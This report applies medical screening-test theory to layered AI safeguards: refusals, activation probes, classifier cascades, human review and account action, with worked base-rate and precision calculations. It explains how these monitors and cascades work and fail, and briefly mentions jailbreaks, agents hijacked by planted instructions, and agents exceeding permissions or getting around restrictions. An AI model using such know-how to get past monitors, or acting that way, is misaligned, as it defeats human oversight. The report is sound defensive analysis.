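# Layered AI safety detectors analysed with the theory of medical screening tests

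## What a screening test is and what a layered AI safeguard consists of

A screening test is a quick examination that sorts apparently healthy people into those who probably have a disease and those who probably do not. An American conference on chronic disease adopted roughly this definition in 1951 and added that such a test "is not intended to be diagnostic", so people with suspicious results are sent to a physician for diagnosis. Wilson and Jungner (1968) adopted the definition for the World Health Organization in *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*. They pointed out that staff with modest training can run a quick test on everybody, which saves the time of highly trained people for the few who need it.

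Companies that run large AI models face a similar problem. A chatbot or coding agent handles millions of exchanges a day, and nearly all of them are harmless. In a very few, somebody wants help with a cyberattack or a weapon, or the model does something that nobody authorised. No staff could read every exchange, so developers use several imperfect checks on the model. Epidemiologists have long studied the effects of combining imperfect tests for a rare condition, and their arithmetic applies equally well to these exchanges.

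In this report, a detector is any software or human reviewer that examines an exchange or an action and returns a flag or a score. A stack is a set of detectors whose outputs inform a single decision.

### The two-by-two table

In an invented example, a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. The share of harmful exchanges, here 1 in 100,000, is the base rate, which epidemiologists call prevalence. The service has a single detector that flags 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges and mistakenly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

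| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (true positives) | 99,999 (false positives) | 100,089 |
| Passed | 10 (false negatives) | 9,899,901 (true negatives) | 9,899,911 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

The columns give the detector's properties. Its sensitivity, the share of harmful cases it flags, is 90 out of 100, or 90%. AI papers call this recall or the true-positive rate. Its miss rate is the remaining 10%. Its specificity, the share of harmless cases it passes, is 99%, and its false-positive rate is 1%. The likelihood ratio of a flag is 90% divided by 1%, or 90, which means the detector is 90 times as likely to flag a harmful case as a harmless one.

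Reading along the rows instead shows how often each verdict is correct. The positive predictive value (precision, in AI papers) is the probability that a flagged case is harmful, here 90 out of 100,089, or about 1 in 1,100. The negative predictive value is the probability that a passed case is harmless, here 99.9999%. This second figure means very little because almost all cases are harmless, so even a detector that never flagged anything would reach 99.999%.

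The predictive values, which are the row figures, depend heavily on the base rate, and Bayes' rule gives the exact relationship. Sensitivity and specificity, the column figures, do not involve the base rate. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, accordingly argues that sensitivity and specificity mostly describe a test against a reference standard, and that predictive values are more informative in actual screening. A reference standard is the procedure accepted as settling who has the disease, such as a biopsy, and the table cannot be filled in without one.

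### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Many tests return a number, and somebody has to decide where "positive" begins. Wilson and Jungner give the example of a blood haemoglobin test for anaemia in a group of 100 women, 20 of whom are anaemic. With the cut-off at 12 grams per 100 millilitres, the test finds 19 of the 20 and wrongly picks out 10 of the 80 healthy women. With the cut-off at 10 grams, the same test finds only 15 of the anaemic women, but the false positives drop to 2.

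AI detectors have the same kind of threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind screens prompts for cyberattacks with a probe, a small classifier that uses the internal activations the main model already computes when it processes a prompt. The probe produces a score, and a score above the threshold can trigger a countermeasure. The scores of harmful and harmless prompts overlap, since a request to attack a website can look much like a request to defend one. Any threshold within the overlap therefore misclassifies some prompts of each kind. Lowering it catches more harmful prompts but also flags more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both errors together requires a detector that separates the two groups better.

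A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's sensitivity against its false-positive rate at every threshold. It runs from the bottom-left corner, where the detector flags nothing and both rates are zero, to the top-right corner, where it flags everything and both are 100%. The two haemoglobin cut-offs are two points on such a curve, one with 95% sensitivity and a 12.5% false-positive rate, the other with 75% sensitivity and a 2.5% false-positive rate. The curve for a detector that flags at random follows the diagonal between the two corners, and the curve for a good detector rises well above that diagonal, towards the top left.

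Which point on the curve to use depends on how bad each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimising a weighted sum in which the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as the miss rate on attacks. Even with these weights, a single missed attack can count for far more than a single false flag, because harmless exchanges are so much more common. In the running example there are about 100,000 of them for every harmful one, so one missed attack would count as much as some 10,000 false flags. Suppose a stricter threshold cut the detector's sensitivity from 90% to 75% and its false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1%. It would miss 15 more harmful exchanges a day and flag 90,000 fewer harmless ones, or 6,000 fewer for each extra miss. By those weights the looser threshold is still better, but a developer whose false flags interrupt paying customers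 might well choose the stricter one.

### Where the theory comes from

Sensitivity and specificity began as terms in serology in the early twentieth century, when laboratories were developing blood tests for syphilis. *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis* (Yerushalmy, 1947) gave them the definitions that later became standard. Sensitivity is the probability of a correct diagnosis among positive cases, and specificity is the same probability among negative cases. Yerushalmy worked on tuberculosis control in the United States and was responding to a disagreement over chest X-rays. Five experts had read the same 1,256 films, and one picked out 56 as suggestive of tuberculosis while another picked out 100. No one could be certain which reader was right, because the only way to identify the true cases was to use one of the techniques being assessed. Two decades later,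 Wilson and Jungner set out ten principles for deciding when screening is worth doing, which include an accepted treatment, a suitable test and a sensible cost. They did not require the disease to be common. Phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder, is extremely rare but warrants screening because missing it early in life has such serious consequences. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied a textbook puzzle about a positive test for a rare disease to software that looks for intruders in computer logs, and concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor for such software.

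### The layers around a deployed model

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before the company released a model with exceptional hacking ability, lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection with "threat disruption" as the protections against misuse. The usual stack can be divided a little more finely into five layers.

The innermost layer is the model's own training to decline harmful requests. A refusal is in effect a flag, although the model gives its verdict and responds to the request in a single act. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals, the new model refused 91.5% of requests for disallowed cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor. These figures are sensitivities on deliberately hard cases, so they don't show what share of ordinary harmful requests the model would refuse. Kramár and colleagues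 start from the view that refusal training is not robust enough on its own, which is why developers add detectors that don't rely on the model's own judgement.

The second layer is a cheap screen that can run on every exchange, such as a probe. The third is a costlier classifier, often a second language model instructed to judge the exchange. Running a comparably capable model over all traffic could double the cost of the service, so developers have good reason to reserve it for cases that the cheap screen leaves in doubt. The fourth layer is human reviewers, who are few and slow and see only what earlier layers send them. The last layer is action against accounts. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts that it considers higher risk, and a developer can also shut an account down. Strictly speaking, this is treatment and not detection, but it affects later detection because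 the safeguards then apply more scrutiny to an account with a bad record.

In practice, the layers don't always run in the order listed. A probe can return its score while the main model is still processing the prompt, before the model answers or refuses.

A layered safeguard may look for misuse, where a person wants the model to do harm, or for misbehaviour by the model, where an agent working on a legitimate task exceeds its permissions or gets around a restriction. OpenAI treats these as separate pathways to harm and has separate monitors for the second, which check the model's reasoning and actions and can halt a task automatically. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the version used inside the company also pages staff who can stop the work. In some of OpenAI's products, the monitor instead pauses the task and asks the user to review the action before it goes ahead.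 The user can serve as the confirming test for misbehaviour by the model, but not for misuse, because there the user is the one under suspicion.

### How far the comparison holds

| Medicine | AI safeguard |
|---|---|
| Patient | Exchange |
| Disease | Harm |
| Screening test | Detector |
| Confirmatory test | Second-stage classifier or human reviewer |
| Reference standard | Expert label |

The comparison in the second row is the weakest. A person either has tuberculosis or does not, but whether an exchange counts as harmful depends partly on the developer's policy. A request to check code for security holes could come from a defender doing routine work or an attacker looking for a way in, and the developer must decide which such requests to allow. OpenAI opens advanced security work to selected testers and restricts it for accounts it distrusts, so the same request can be acceptable from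 one user and not from another. A sensitivity of 90% therefore means that the detector flags 90% of the exchanges that one developer's labellers count as harmful under one policy, and two companies' figures may not measure the same thing.

Doctors, too, sometimes have to choose where disease begins. Wilson and Jungner observed that blood pressure and blood sugar seem to vary continuously across a population, with no gap between the sick and the well. They noted that if everyone above the chosen line counts as diseased by definition, false positives cannot in theory exist. One of their ten principles is that there should be an agreed policy on whom to treat as patients, which is close to what a usage policy does for an AI service.

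The comparison in the first row is imperfect because an exchange, unlike a patient, is not a natural unit. The system card notes that in high-risk conversations about self-harm or violence, the intent typically becomes clear only from the conversation as a whole. Kramár and colleagues built test conversations that start innocently and turn malicious over several turns. The error rates depend on whether one counts messages, conversations or accounts. Suppose a harmless user has 100 exchanges in a month and the detector's false-positive rate is 1% per exchange. If false flags are independent, the user has a 63% chance of receiving at least one. A policy of acting against any account with a single flag would then affect most harmless users with this many exchanges. In practice, false flags probably cluster on people such as security professionals, who would be flagged more often than this calculation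 suggests, while most other users would be flagged less often.

### The AND rule and the OR rule

There are two simple ways to combine two detectors. Under the AND rule, the stack acts only if both flag the case, and under the OR rule, it acts if either does. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence*, record the nicknames "believe the negative" for the AND rule and "believe the positive" for the OR rule. Each nickname describes which verdict wins when the tests disagree.

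Gass (2020), in *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, considers two tests for tropical diseases. One has 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity, and the other has 80% and 99%. If the tests err independently, the AND rule, which requires both to be positive, gives a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 99.85%. The OR rule, which requires only one positive, gives 99% and 84.15%. The AND rule therefore produces fewer false alarms but more misses than either test alone, and the OR rule does the opposite.

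From here on, serial testing means the AND rule and parallel testing means the OR rule. The medical literature uses these terms inconsistently. Fanshawe and colleagues use them to describe the schedule, calling testing serial if the first result decides whether a person takes the second test and parallel if everyone takes both. Gass also uses "parallel" for the schedule, and allows either rule for reading the results. Here the terms refer to the rule because the error rates of the final decision depend on it, and the schedule can make it unclear which rule is in force.

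AI safeguard layers that can each block an exchange by themselves are a form of parallel testing, even though they run one after another. A harmful exchange gets through only if every layer misses it, just as it would if both detectors examined everything and one flag were enough to block. Exchanges that the first layer blocks skip the second, whose verdict could not change the outcome. This saves money but leaves no record of what the second detector would have decided. The layers are serial only where a flag from the first does nothing except send the exchange to the second, which can clear it.

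Real stacks mix the two arrangements. The model may refuse a request on its own, so refusal works in parallel with the layers behind it. Within those layers, a screen that takes little compute and a classifier that takes more may both have to flag the request before the system acts. The probe at Google DeepMind can also work in a third way, with two thresholds. The system passes low scores, flags high ones, and sends only those in between to a language model for a decision. This arrangement is also known in medical statistics, where Fanshawe and colleagues list it as "believe the extreme".

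## What a flag means when harm is rare

Whoever handles a flag needs to know how likely the flagged exchange is to be harmful. This probability is called the positive predictive value, and when harm is rare it can be very low even if the detector seldom errs. A footnote in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

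### Bayes' rule in two forms

Let b be the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. There are two ways to work out what share of all cases are both harmful and flagged. One starts from the harmful cases and takes the part that the detector flags, which gives b × s. The other starts from the flagged cases and takes the part that is harmful, which gives the overall flag rate times the positive predictive value (PPV). The two answers must agree, so the PPV equals b × s divided by the flag rate. Harmful cases contribute b × s to the flag rate and harmless ones contribute (1 − b) × f, and therefore

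PPV = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

A detector with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, run on the 10 million daily exchanges of the running example, flags 95 of the 100 harmful exchanges and 99,999 of the harmless ones. Its PPV is 95 out of 100,094, so about one in a thousand flagged exchanges is harmful.

The rule is often easier to use with odds. The odds of harm are the probability that a case is harmful divided by the probability that it is harmless. If one writes out Bayes' rule for each of these and divides the first by the second, the flag rate cancels, which leaves

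odds after a flag = b / (1 − b) × s / f

The first factor is the prior odds, which depend only on the traffic. The second is the likelihood ratio of a flag. Here the prior odds are 1 to 99,999 and the likelihood ratio is 95, so the odds of harm after a flag are 95 to 99,999, or about 1 to 1,053. A flag is strong evidence because it multiplies the odds of harm by 95, but harm is still unlikely because the prior odds were very low.

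For half the flags to be right, the odds that a flagged case is harmful must be even, which requires a likelihood ratio of 99,999. With 95% sensitivity, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000. Perfect sensitivity would relax this requirement only slightly, to 1 in 99,999.

| False-positive rate | False flags a day | PPV at 70% sensitivity | PPV at 95% | PPV at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
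| 1% | 99,999 | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 6.5% | 8.7% | 9.1% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 41% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 88% | 90% | 91% |

In the upper rows, each tenfold cut in the false-positive rate multiplies the PPV by nearly ten. Sensitivity has little effect on how far to trust a flag, since raising it from 70% to 100% multiplies the PPV by at most about 1.4. It still matters a great deal for safety, because a detector with 70% sensitivity misses 30 harmful exchanges a day.

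### Axelsson's calculation

The earlier conclusion that false alarms limit intrusion detection rests on the same calculation. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen workstations and users that generates 1,000,000 audit records a day. Two intrusions a day each leave traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million are evidence of an intrusion, twice the base rate of the running example. One security officer, who probably has other duties, responds to the alarms.

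If the software catches every intrusion and gives a false alarm on 1 record in 100,000, then 66% of alarms are genuine. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the figure is still 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are genuine, even with perfect detection. Axelsson counted records in blocks of ten, which gives about 100 false alarms a day and two real ones. One officer might be able to check that many, but Axelsson thought that by then nobody would care when the alarm went off.

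That judgement about people is the weakest part of the argument. There were no experiments on how staff respond to intrusion alarms, so Axelsson relied on studies of operators in settings such as power stations, paper mills and ships. Those studies suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm long before half of its warnings are false. The figure of two intrusions a day was also a guess, as Axelsson acknowledged, but readers can put a different base rate into the formula.

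Axelsson then compared the requirement with published tests. Several detectors had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high, so between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would be genuine. A few came close to what was needed. Axelsson saw no reason for the base rate to rise, because faster computers would log more harmless activity and intrusions were unlikely to increase as fast. An AI service has the same problem when it grows. If ordinary traffic doubles and the number of attackers stays the same, the base rate halves and the PPV roughly halves too.

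### Why passes, accuracy and AUROC can mislead

The detector with 95% sensitivity passes about 9.9 million exchanges a day, of which 5 are harmful, so about one pass in 2 million is wrong. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 5% divided by 99%, or about 1 to 20, which means it lowers the odds of harm by a factor of about 20. The rest of a pass's reliability comes from the rarity of harm, as with the negative predictive value earlier. Axelsson called this the base-rate fallacy in reverse. The useful figures for safety are the number of harmful exchanges that get through, here 5 a day, and the damage each could do.

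Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is misleading here. The detector's 99,999 false flags count as errors and lower its accuracy to 99%. A detector that never flags anything would have a higher accuracy, 99.999%, even though it would catch no harmful cases.

Researchers often report the AUROC instead, which is the area under the ROC curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. It does not depend on the base rate. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) works out the consequences for detectors of hijacked AI agents, which an outsider has redirected by planting instructions in material the agents read. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, and at its chosen threshold it caught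 77.1% of attacks and flagged 19.2% of harmless sessions. If half the sessions in a test set were attacks, about 80% of its flags would be right. That share falls to 7.6% if 2% of sessions are attacks, and to 0.4% if 0.1% are. At the running example's base rate, about 1 flag in 25,000 would be right.

A second detector in the same study had a modestly higher AUROC of 0.936, but its PPV at a 2% attack rate was 23.8%, mostly because it flagged only 4.5% of harmless sessions. Abbasi and colleagues also examined eleven published evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share. Precision figures from test sets like these are a poor guide to precision in a service where attacks are rare.

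AUROC can even rank detectors in the wrong order. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe with language models prompted to act as classifiers. On a set of 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless security requests, the probe had an AUROC of 0.962 and Kimi K3, one of the language models, had 0.948. At the strictest thresholds, though, the probe caught 67.6% of harmful requests and flagged 2% of harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 57.6% and flagged 0.13%. The likelihood ratio of a flag was therefore about 34 for the probe and over 400 for Kimi K3. Kimi K3's ratio is uncertain because 0.13% of 750 is a single request, but the other two language models also flagged only one or two harmless requests.

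The ranking changes because AUROC averages over the whole curve, most of which covers thresholds that would flag far too much harmless traffic. Alfano and colleagues therefore also report the area up to a false-positive rate of 10%, where all three language models beat the probe on this test. Even 10% is about ten thousand times the rate the running example requires. Measuring rates that low takes very large test sets. One of the language models flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, which is still compatible with a false-positive rate of 0.12%, more than a hundred times the required rate.

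### Messages, conversations and users

False flags add up across the messages in a conversation, just as they do over a month of use. If errors are independent and the false-positive rate per message is f, the chance of flagging a harmless conversation of n messages is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, which is close to n × f when n × f is small. At a rate of 0.1% per message, a detector flags about 5% of harmless 50-message conversations. The share is lower when errors cluster, as when a nurse who asks about lethal doses trips the detector several times in one conversation.

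This compounding alone does not make flags less reliable. Suppose the 10 million exchanges form 200,000 conversations of 50 messages each, and the 100 harmful messages all fall in different conversations. The base rate per conversation is 1 in 2,000, fifty times the rate per message, but the false-positive rate is also almost fifty times higher. Just under 1% of flags are correct, whether they apply to messages or conversations. If 10 persistent users instead each send ten of the harmful messages in a single conversation, the detector will almost certainly flag all 10 conversations, along with nearly 9,800 harmless ones, so about 1 flagged conversation in 1,000 is harmful.

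Persistence can also help the detector. If the system acted only on conversations with at least three flags, it would still catch nearly all of those 10, and if errors were independent, it would act on only about 4 harmless conversations a day. The nurse's conversation shows why real errors would not be independent, so more harmless conversations would reach three flags.

Actual base rates also depend on the unit being counted. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Either figure can serve as the base rate, provided that the sensitivity and false-positive rate are for the same unit.

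Developers can keep false alarms from piling up in two ways. They can set the threshold for the unit on which the system acts, such as a whole session. Alfano and colleagues chose theirs so that at most 1% or 5% of harmless validation sessions would contain any flag, because one false flag can interrupt the session. Their probe scores every token (a word fragment that the model processes), and some of their test sessions ran to a million tokens. Developers can also smooth the scores. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) averages a probe's scores over a sliding window of tokens, so that one spuriously high score cannot flag an entire exchange.

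### Where the base rate is higher

A detector that is useful in one place can be nearly useless in another. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* (Pokharel, White and colleagues, 2022) models a rapid Covid test with 70% sensitivity and 97% specificity, used on 100,000 people. In a hospital where 20% are infected, 14,000 of the 16,400 positive results are correct, or 85%. In border screening, where 0.05% are infected, about 35 of the 3,034 positive results are correct, or about 1%, even though the test's likelihood ratio is 23 in both places.

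An AI developer can look for a setting where harm is more common, as disease is in a hospital, by running a detector only on conversations about a sensitive topic or on accounts already under suspicion. The base rates below are invented, and both columns assume 95% sensitivity.

| Cases examined | Base rate | PPV at a 1% false-positive rate | PPV at a 26% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.004% |
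| A sensitive topic | 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 0.4% |
| A suspect account | 1 in 10 | 91% | 29% |

The last column is included because narrowing the traffic can also change the false-positive rate. In tests for *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a set of classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder one. Restricting a detector to advanced chemistry raises the base rate but also removes most of the easy harmless cases. With the table's figures, moving from all traffic to the sensitive topic multiplies the PPV by about 90 if the false-positive rate stays at 1%, but only by about 4 if it rises to 26%. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so the mistakes may partly be due to smaller classifiers not understanding the chemistry.

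A published false-positive rate means little unless the reader knows which harmless cases were used to measure it. At one fixed threshold, Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 5.44% of the harmless sessions in its main test set and 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. Abbasi and colleagues found that their first detector flagged 11.8% of plain harmless sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless cases that are difficult to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its PPV (the share of flagged sessions that are attacks) was 11.7% against the plain sessions and 3.9% against the hard negatives.

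Context helps most when it raises the base rate of harm without also raising the share of harmless requests that look harmful. An account's record of confirmed violations may do this, since it is evidence about the person that doesn't depend on how the current request is worded. Earlier flags from the same detector are worth much less, because a harmless user who set it off last week will probably do so again. Screening the whole user population is hard because the base rate is so low. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that hackers are such a small proportion of users that, even with a good detector, a flagged user may still be more likely to be a normal user than a hacker.

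### When a flag only triggers a second look

A low PPV may matter less if nobody acts on a flag directly. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that the first classifier can produce more false positives without frustrating users, because it refuses nothing itself and only escalates suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. In one version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, about 10% of traffic went on to the second classifier. In the running example, that would be a million exchanges a day, at most 100 of them harmful, so the first-stage PPV would be at most 1 in 10,000. But users need not know that their exchanges were flagged, and false alarms don't make the second classifier less attentive, as they might a human reviewer.

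The argument holds for the first stage. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) gives the share of cases that need a second test after a positive first one as b × s + (1 − b) × f, where b is the base rate of harm, s is the first test's sensitivity and f is its false-positive rate. This is the same quantity as the flag rate in Bayes' rule. When b is tiny, it is almost exactly f, so if harm became ten times rarer, the number of second tests would barely change. A developer can therefore set the first threshold by weighing the burden of second tests against the harmful exchanges that a stricter threshold would let through.

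The argument fails once the system does something to a user. If the first classifier catches 95 of the 100 harmful exchanges and escalates a million in all, about 1 in 10,500 escalated exchanges is harmful. For half of the final flags to be correct, the second classifier needs a likelihood ratio of about 10,500 on exchanges the first has already flagged. The first classifier raises the odds of harm by a factor of 9.5, and the whole system must raise them by a factor of 99,999 to reach that target.

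People are a poor choice for the second look when nearly every flag is false. If reviewers spent two minutes on each of the 100,094 daily flags from the detector with a 1% false-positive rate, the work would take more than 400 full-time staff and find 95 harmful exchanges a day. Axelsson's worry about operators who stop believing the alarm would fully apply. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several automated layers that come before the human response when the company monitors its own agents: probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

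How often the final verdict must be right depends on what it triggers. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's finished system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, down from 0.38% for the previous generation. In the running example, that would mean 5,000 flags a day, at least 4,900 of them on harmless exchanges. A developer might well accept this if each flag blocks a single answer, since only about 1 in 2,000 harmless exchanges would be refused. If every flag closed an account, the system would shut out thousands of innocent users a day.

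## Serial testing: a cheap screen followed by a confirming test

The running example requires a likelihood ratio of about 100,000 for half of all flags to be right, and no detector described so far comes near that. Doctors who face the same problem use serial testing, giving a better test only to the people flagged by a quick one. Combining several ordinary tests this way can nearly eliminate false alarms, though each test also misses some real cases.

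### Why the error rates multiply

Suppose two detectors with sensitivities s₁ and s₂ examine a harmful exchange. The probability that both flag it is the probability that the first flags it, times the probability that the second flags it given that the first has. If the two err independently among harmful exchanges, the first verdict has no bearing on the second, and the second factor is just s₂. The same reasoning applies to harmless exchanges and the false-positive rates f₁ and f₂. For the pair,

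sensitivity = s₁ × s₂

false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂

Dividing the first line by the second shows that the likelihood ratios multiply too. A third detector adds one more factor to each product.

Multiplying reduces sensitivity much less than it reduces the false-positive rate. Two detectors that each have 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate have a joint sensitivity of 90.25% and a joint false-positive rate of 0.01%. Of every 100 harmful exchanges, the first detector catches 95 and the second misses about 5 of those. The second detector also removes 99 of every 100 false flags, so adding it is well worthwhile when nearly all flags are false.

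The formulas require the tests to be independent among harmful cases and, separately, among harmless cases. Gass warns that two tests measuring a similar biological process will probably make some of the same errors, which reduces the gain. If AI detectors tend to wrongly flag the same harmless exchanges, a serial stack will produce more false flags than the product of their false-positive rates predicts.

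### Three stages on 10 million exchanges

In the running example, a cheap screen examines every exchange, a more expensive classifier examines those the screen flags, and a human reviewer examines those the classifier flags. The stack acts only on exchanges that all three flag.

| Stage | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
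| 1. Cheap screen | 95% | 5% | 95 | 499,995 | 0.02% |
| 2. Classifier | 95% | 0.1% | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| 3. Human reviewer | 90% | 1% | 81 | 5 | 94% |

The three likelihood ratios are 19, 950 and 90, and their product is about 1.6 million. Multiplying this by the prior odds of 1 to 99,999 gives odds of about 16 to 1 that an exchange flagged by all three stages is harmful. A developer could reasonably close an account on that evidence. Closing one after the first stage alone would have been indefensible, because only about 1 in 5,300 of its flags was right.

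The stack catches 81 of the 100 harmful exchanges, fewer than any of its three detectors would catch alone. The screen misses 5, the classifier about 5 more, and the reviewer 9. The later stages can't recover the first 5 because they never receive exchanges that the screen passed. Even with a flawless classifier and reviewer, the stack would catch only 95. The stack's sensitivity therefore can't exceed that of its first stage, and a developer should set that stage's threshold with this limit in mind.

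If the developer loosens the screen so that it catches 99% of harmful exchanges and flags 20% of harmless ones, the stack catches about 85 harmful exchanges a day instead of 81. The classifier then examines 2 million exchanges a day instead of 500,000, the reviewer's queue grows from 590 to about 2,100, and final false flags rise from 5 to 20. Catching four more harmful exchanges a day may well be worth this, depending on what each could lead to. Most of the extra burden is computing and staff time, and hardly any of it falls on users.

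Pokharel and colleagues calculated the same trade-off for Covid, using a rapid test followed by a laboratory PCR test for everyone who tested positive. The combined sensitivity was 63%, against 70% for the rapid test alone, and the combined specificity was 99.94%. Among 100,000 hospital patients, 20,000 of them infected, the second test cut false positives from 2,400 to 48. But the sequence missed 7,400 infected patients, 1,400 more than the rapid test alone. At a border where only 50 travellers in 100,000 are infected, the same sequence would miss about 18 of them. Serial testing misses the same share of cases however common they are, so it does the least harm where cases are rare, provided that a single missed case would not be catastrophic.

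### How many tests an HIV diagnosis needs

The best-established serial procedure in medicine is the one for diagnosing HIV, and its history shows how the base rate determines the number of tests. From 1997, the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended requiring two consecutive "reactive" tests for a diagnosis where at least 5% of the people tested had HIV, and three where fewer did. A test is reactive when it responds as it would to an infected sample. The aim was a positive predictive value of at least 99% (WHO, 2019).

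The dividing line follows from the AND rule. The table's figures hold if the tests are independent and each has 99% sensitivity and 98% specificity, the standard WHO designed its strategies around.

| Share of tested people with HIV | PPV after one test | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92.5% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 72% | 99.2% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 33% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 71% | 99.2% |
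| 0.001% | 0.05% | 2% | 55% |

Two tests reach the 99% target when 5% of those tested have HIV, but not when 1% do. Each positive result multiplies the odds of infection by 49.5, so two tests are enough only if at least about 3.9% of those tested are infected, and three are enough only if at least about 0.08% are. The last row uses the base rate from the running example, at which reaching 99% would take five such tests.

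The relevant base rate is the share of infected people among those who come for testing. Successful treatment programmes lower it, because people who know they have HIV and have started treatment have no reason to come back for a diagnosis. WHO (2019) estimated that nearly 80% of people with HIV already knew their status. WHO's *Consolidated guidelines on HIV testing services, 2019* (2020) therefore advised countries to consider moving to three tests as national positivity in testing services fell below 5%. WHO (2023) repeated that the predictive value of the two-test strategy drops considerably below that level. In its later guidance, WHO recommends three tests for all countries, whatever their prevalence, because positivity in most testing services has already fallen below 5%.

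The HIV procedure misses far fewer cases than the three-stage AI example, since three tests with 99% sensitivity together detect 97% of infected people. It also departs from a strict AND rule when results disagree. Someone who is reactive on the first two tests but not on the third gets an inconclusive result, and health workers test that person again after 14 days. A chatbot that has to answer within seconds can't wait that long, though its developer can monitor the user's account more closely afterwards.

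### Order, escalation and cost

Under the AND rule, the order of the tests doesn't affect the accuracy of the final verdict. Pokharel and colleagues make this point about the rapid test and PCR, and it follows from the formulas, since s₁ × s₂ equals s₂ × s₁. Order matters for cost. If the first detector costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first escalates a share e of the traffic, the average cost per exchange is

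c₁ + e × c₂

Suppose the screen in the example uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the classifier uses 100. Running the screen first takes an average of 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units per exchange, because only 5% of exchanges reach the classifier. Running the classifier first takes just over 100 units and gives exactly the same verdicts. Engineers call such a sequence of tests a cascade. When harm is this rare, nearly all of the second-stage compute goes to checking harmless exchanges.

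Serial testing also causes delays. Pokharel and colleagues assumed that a rapid test takes 30 minutes and a PCR result 24 hours. At the border, 97% of travellers would be free to go after half an hour, and the other 3% would have to wait a day. A cascade around an AI model similarly concentrates delays on the cases that its first test flags. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI runs classifiers on the internal activations of GPT-6 Astra as it writes. If they detect a worrying pattern, the system pauses its output to the user while a separate check examines the text. The output then resumes unless the check confirms that the text is harmful.

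### Google's cascade with two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues tested a two-threshold cascade for Gemini in which the language model classifies only the prompts whose probe scores fall between the thresholds.

If a prompt scores above the upper threshold, the probe flags it without confirmation from the language model, so the AND rule applies only to prompts that score between the two thresholds. The cascade's sensitivity is therefore the share of harmful prompts that score above the upper threshold, plus the share that score between the thresholds and that the language model then flags. The false-positive rate is the same sum for harmless prompts.

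In an invented example, a probe scores 40% of harmful exchanges above the upper threshold, 55% between the two thresholds and 5% below the lower one. For harmless exchanges, 0.001% score above the upper threshold, 5% score in the middle and the rest score below the lower one. The language model has 95% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate. Each day, the cascade catches about 92 of the 100 harmful exchanges and flags about 600 harmless ones. If the language model also had to confirm the highest scores, the cascade would catch about 90 and flag about 500. The upper threshold therefore catches about 2 more harmful exchanges a day but adds about 100 false flags. It saves only a little computing because very few exchanges score that high.

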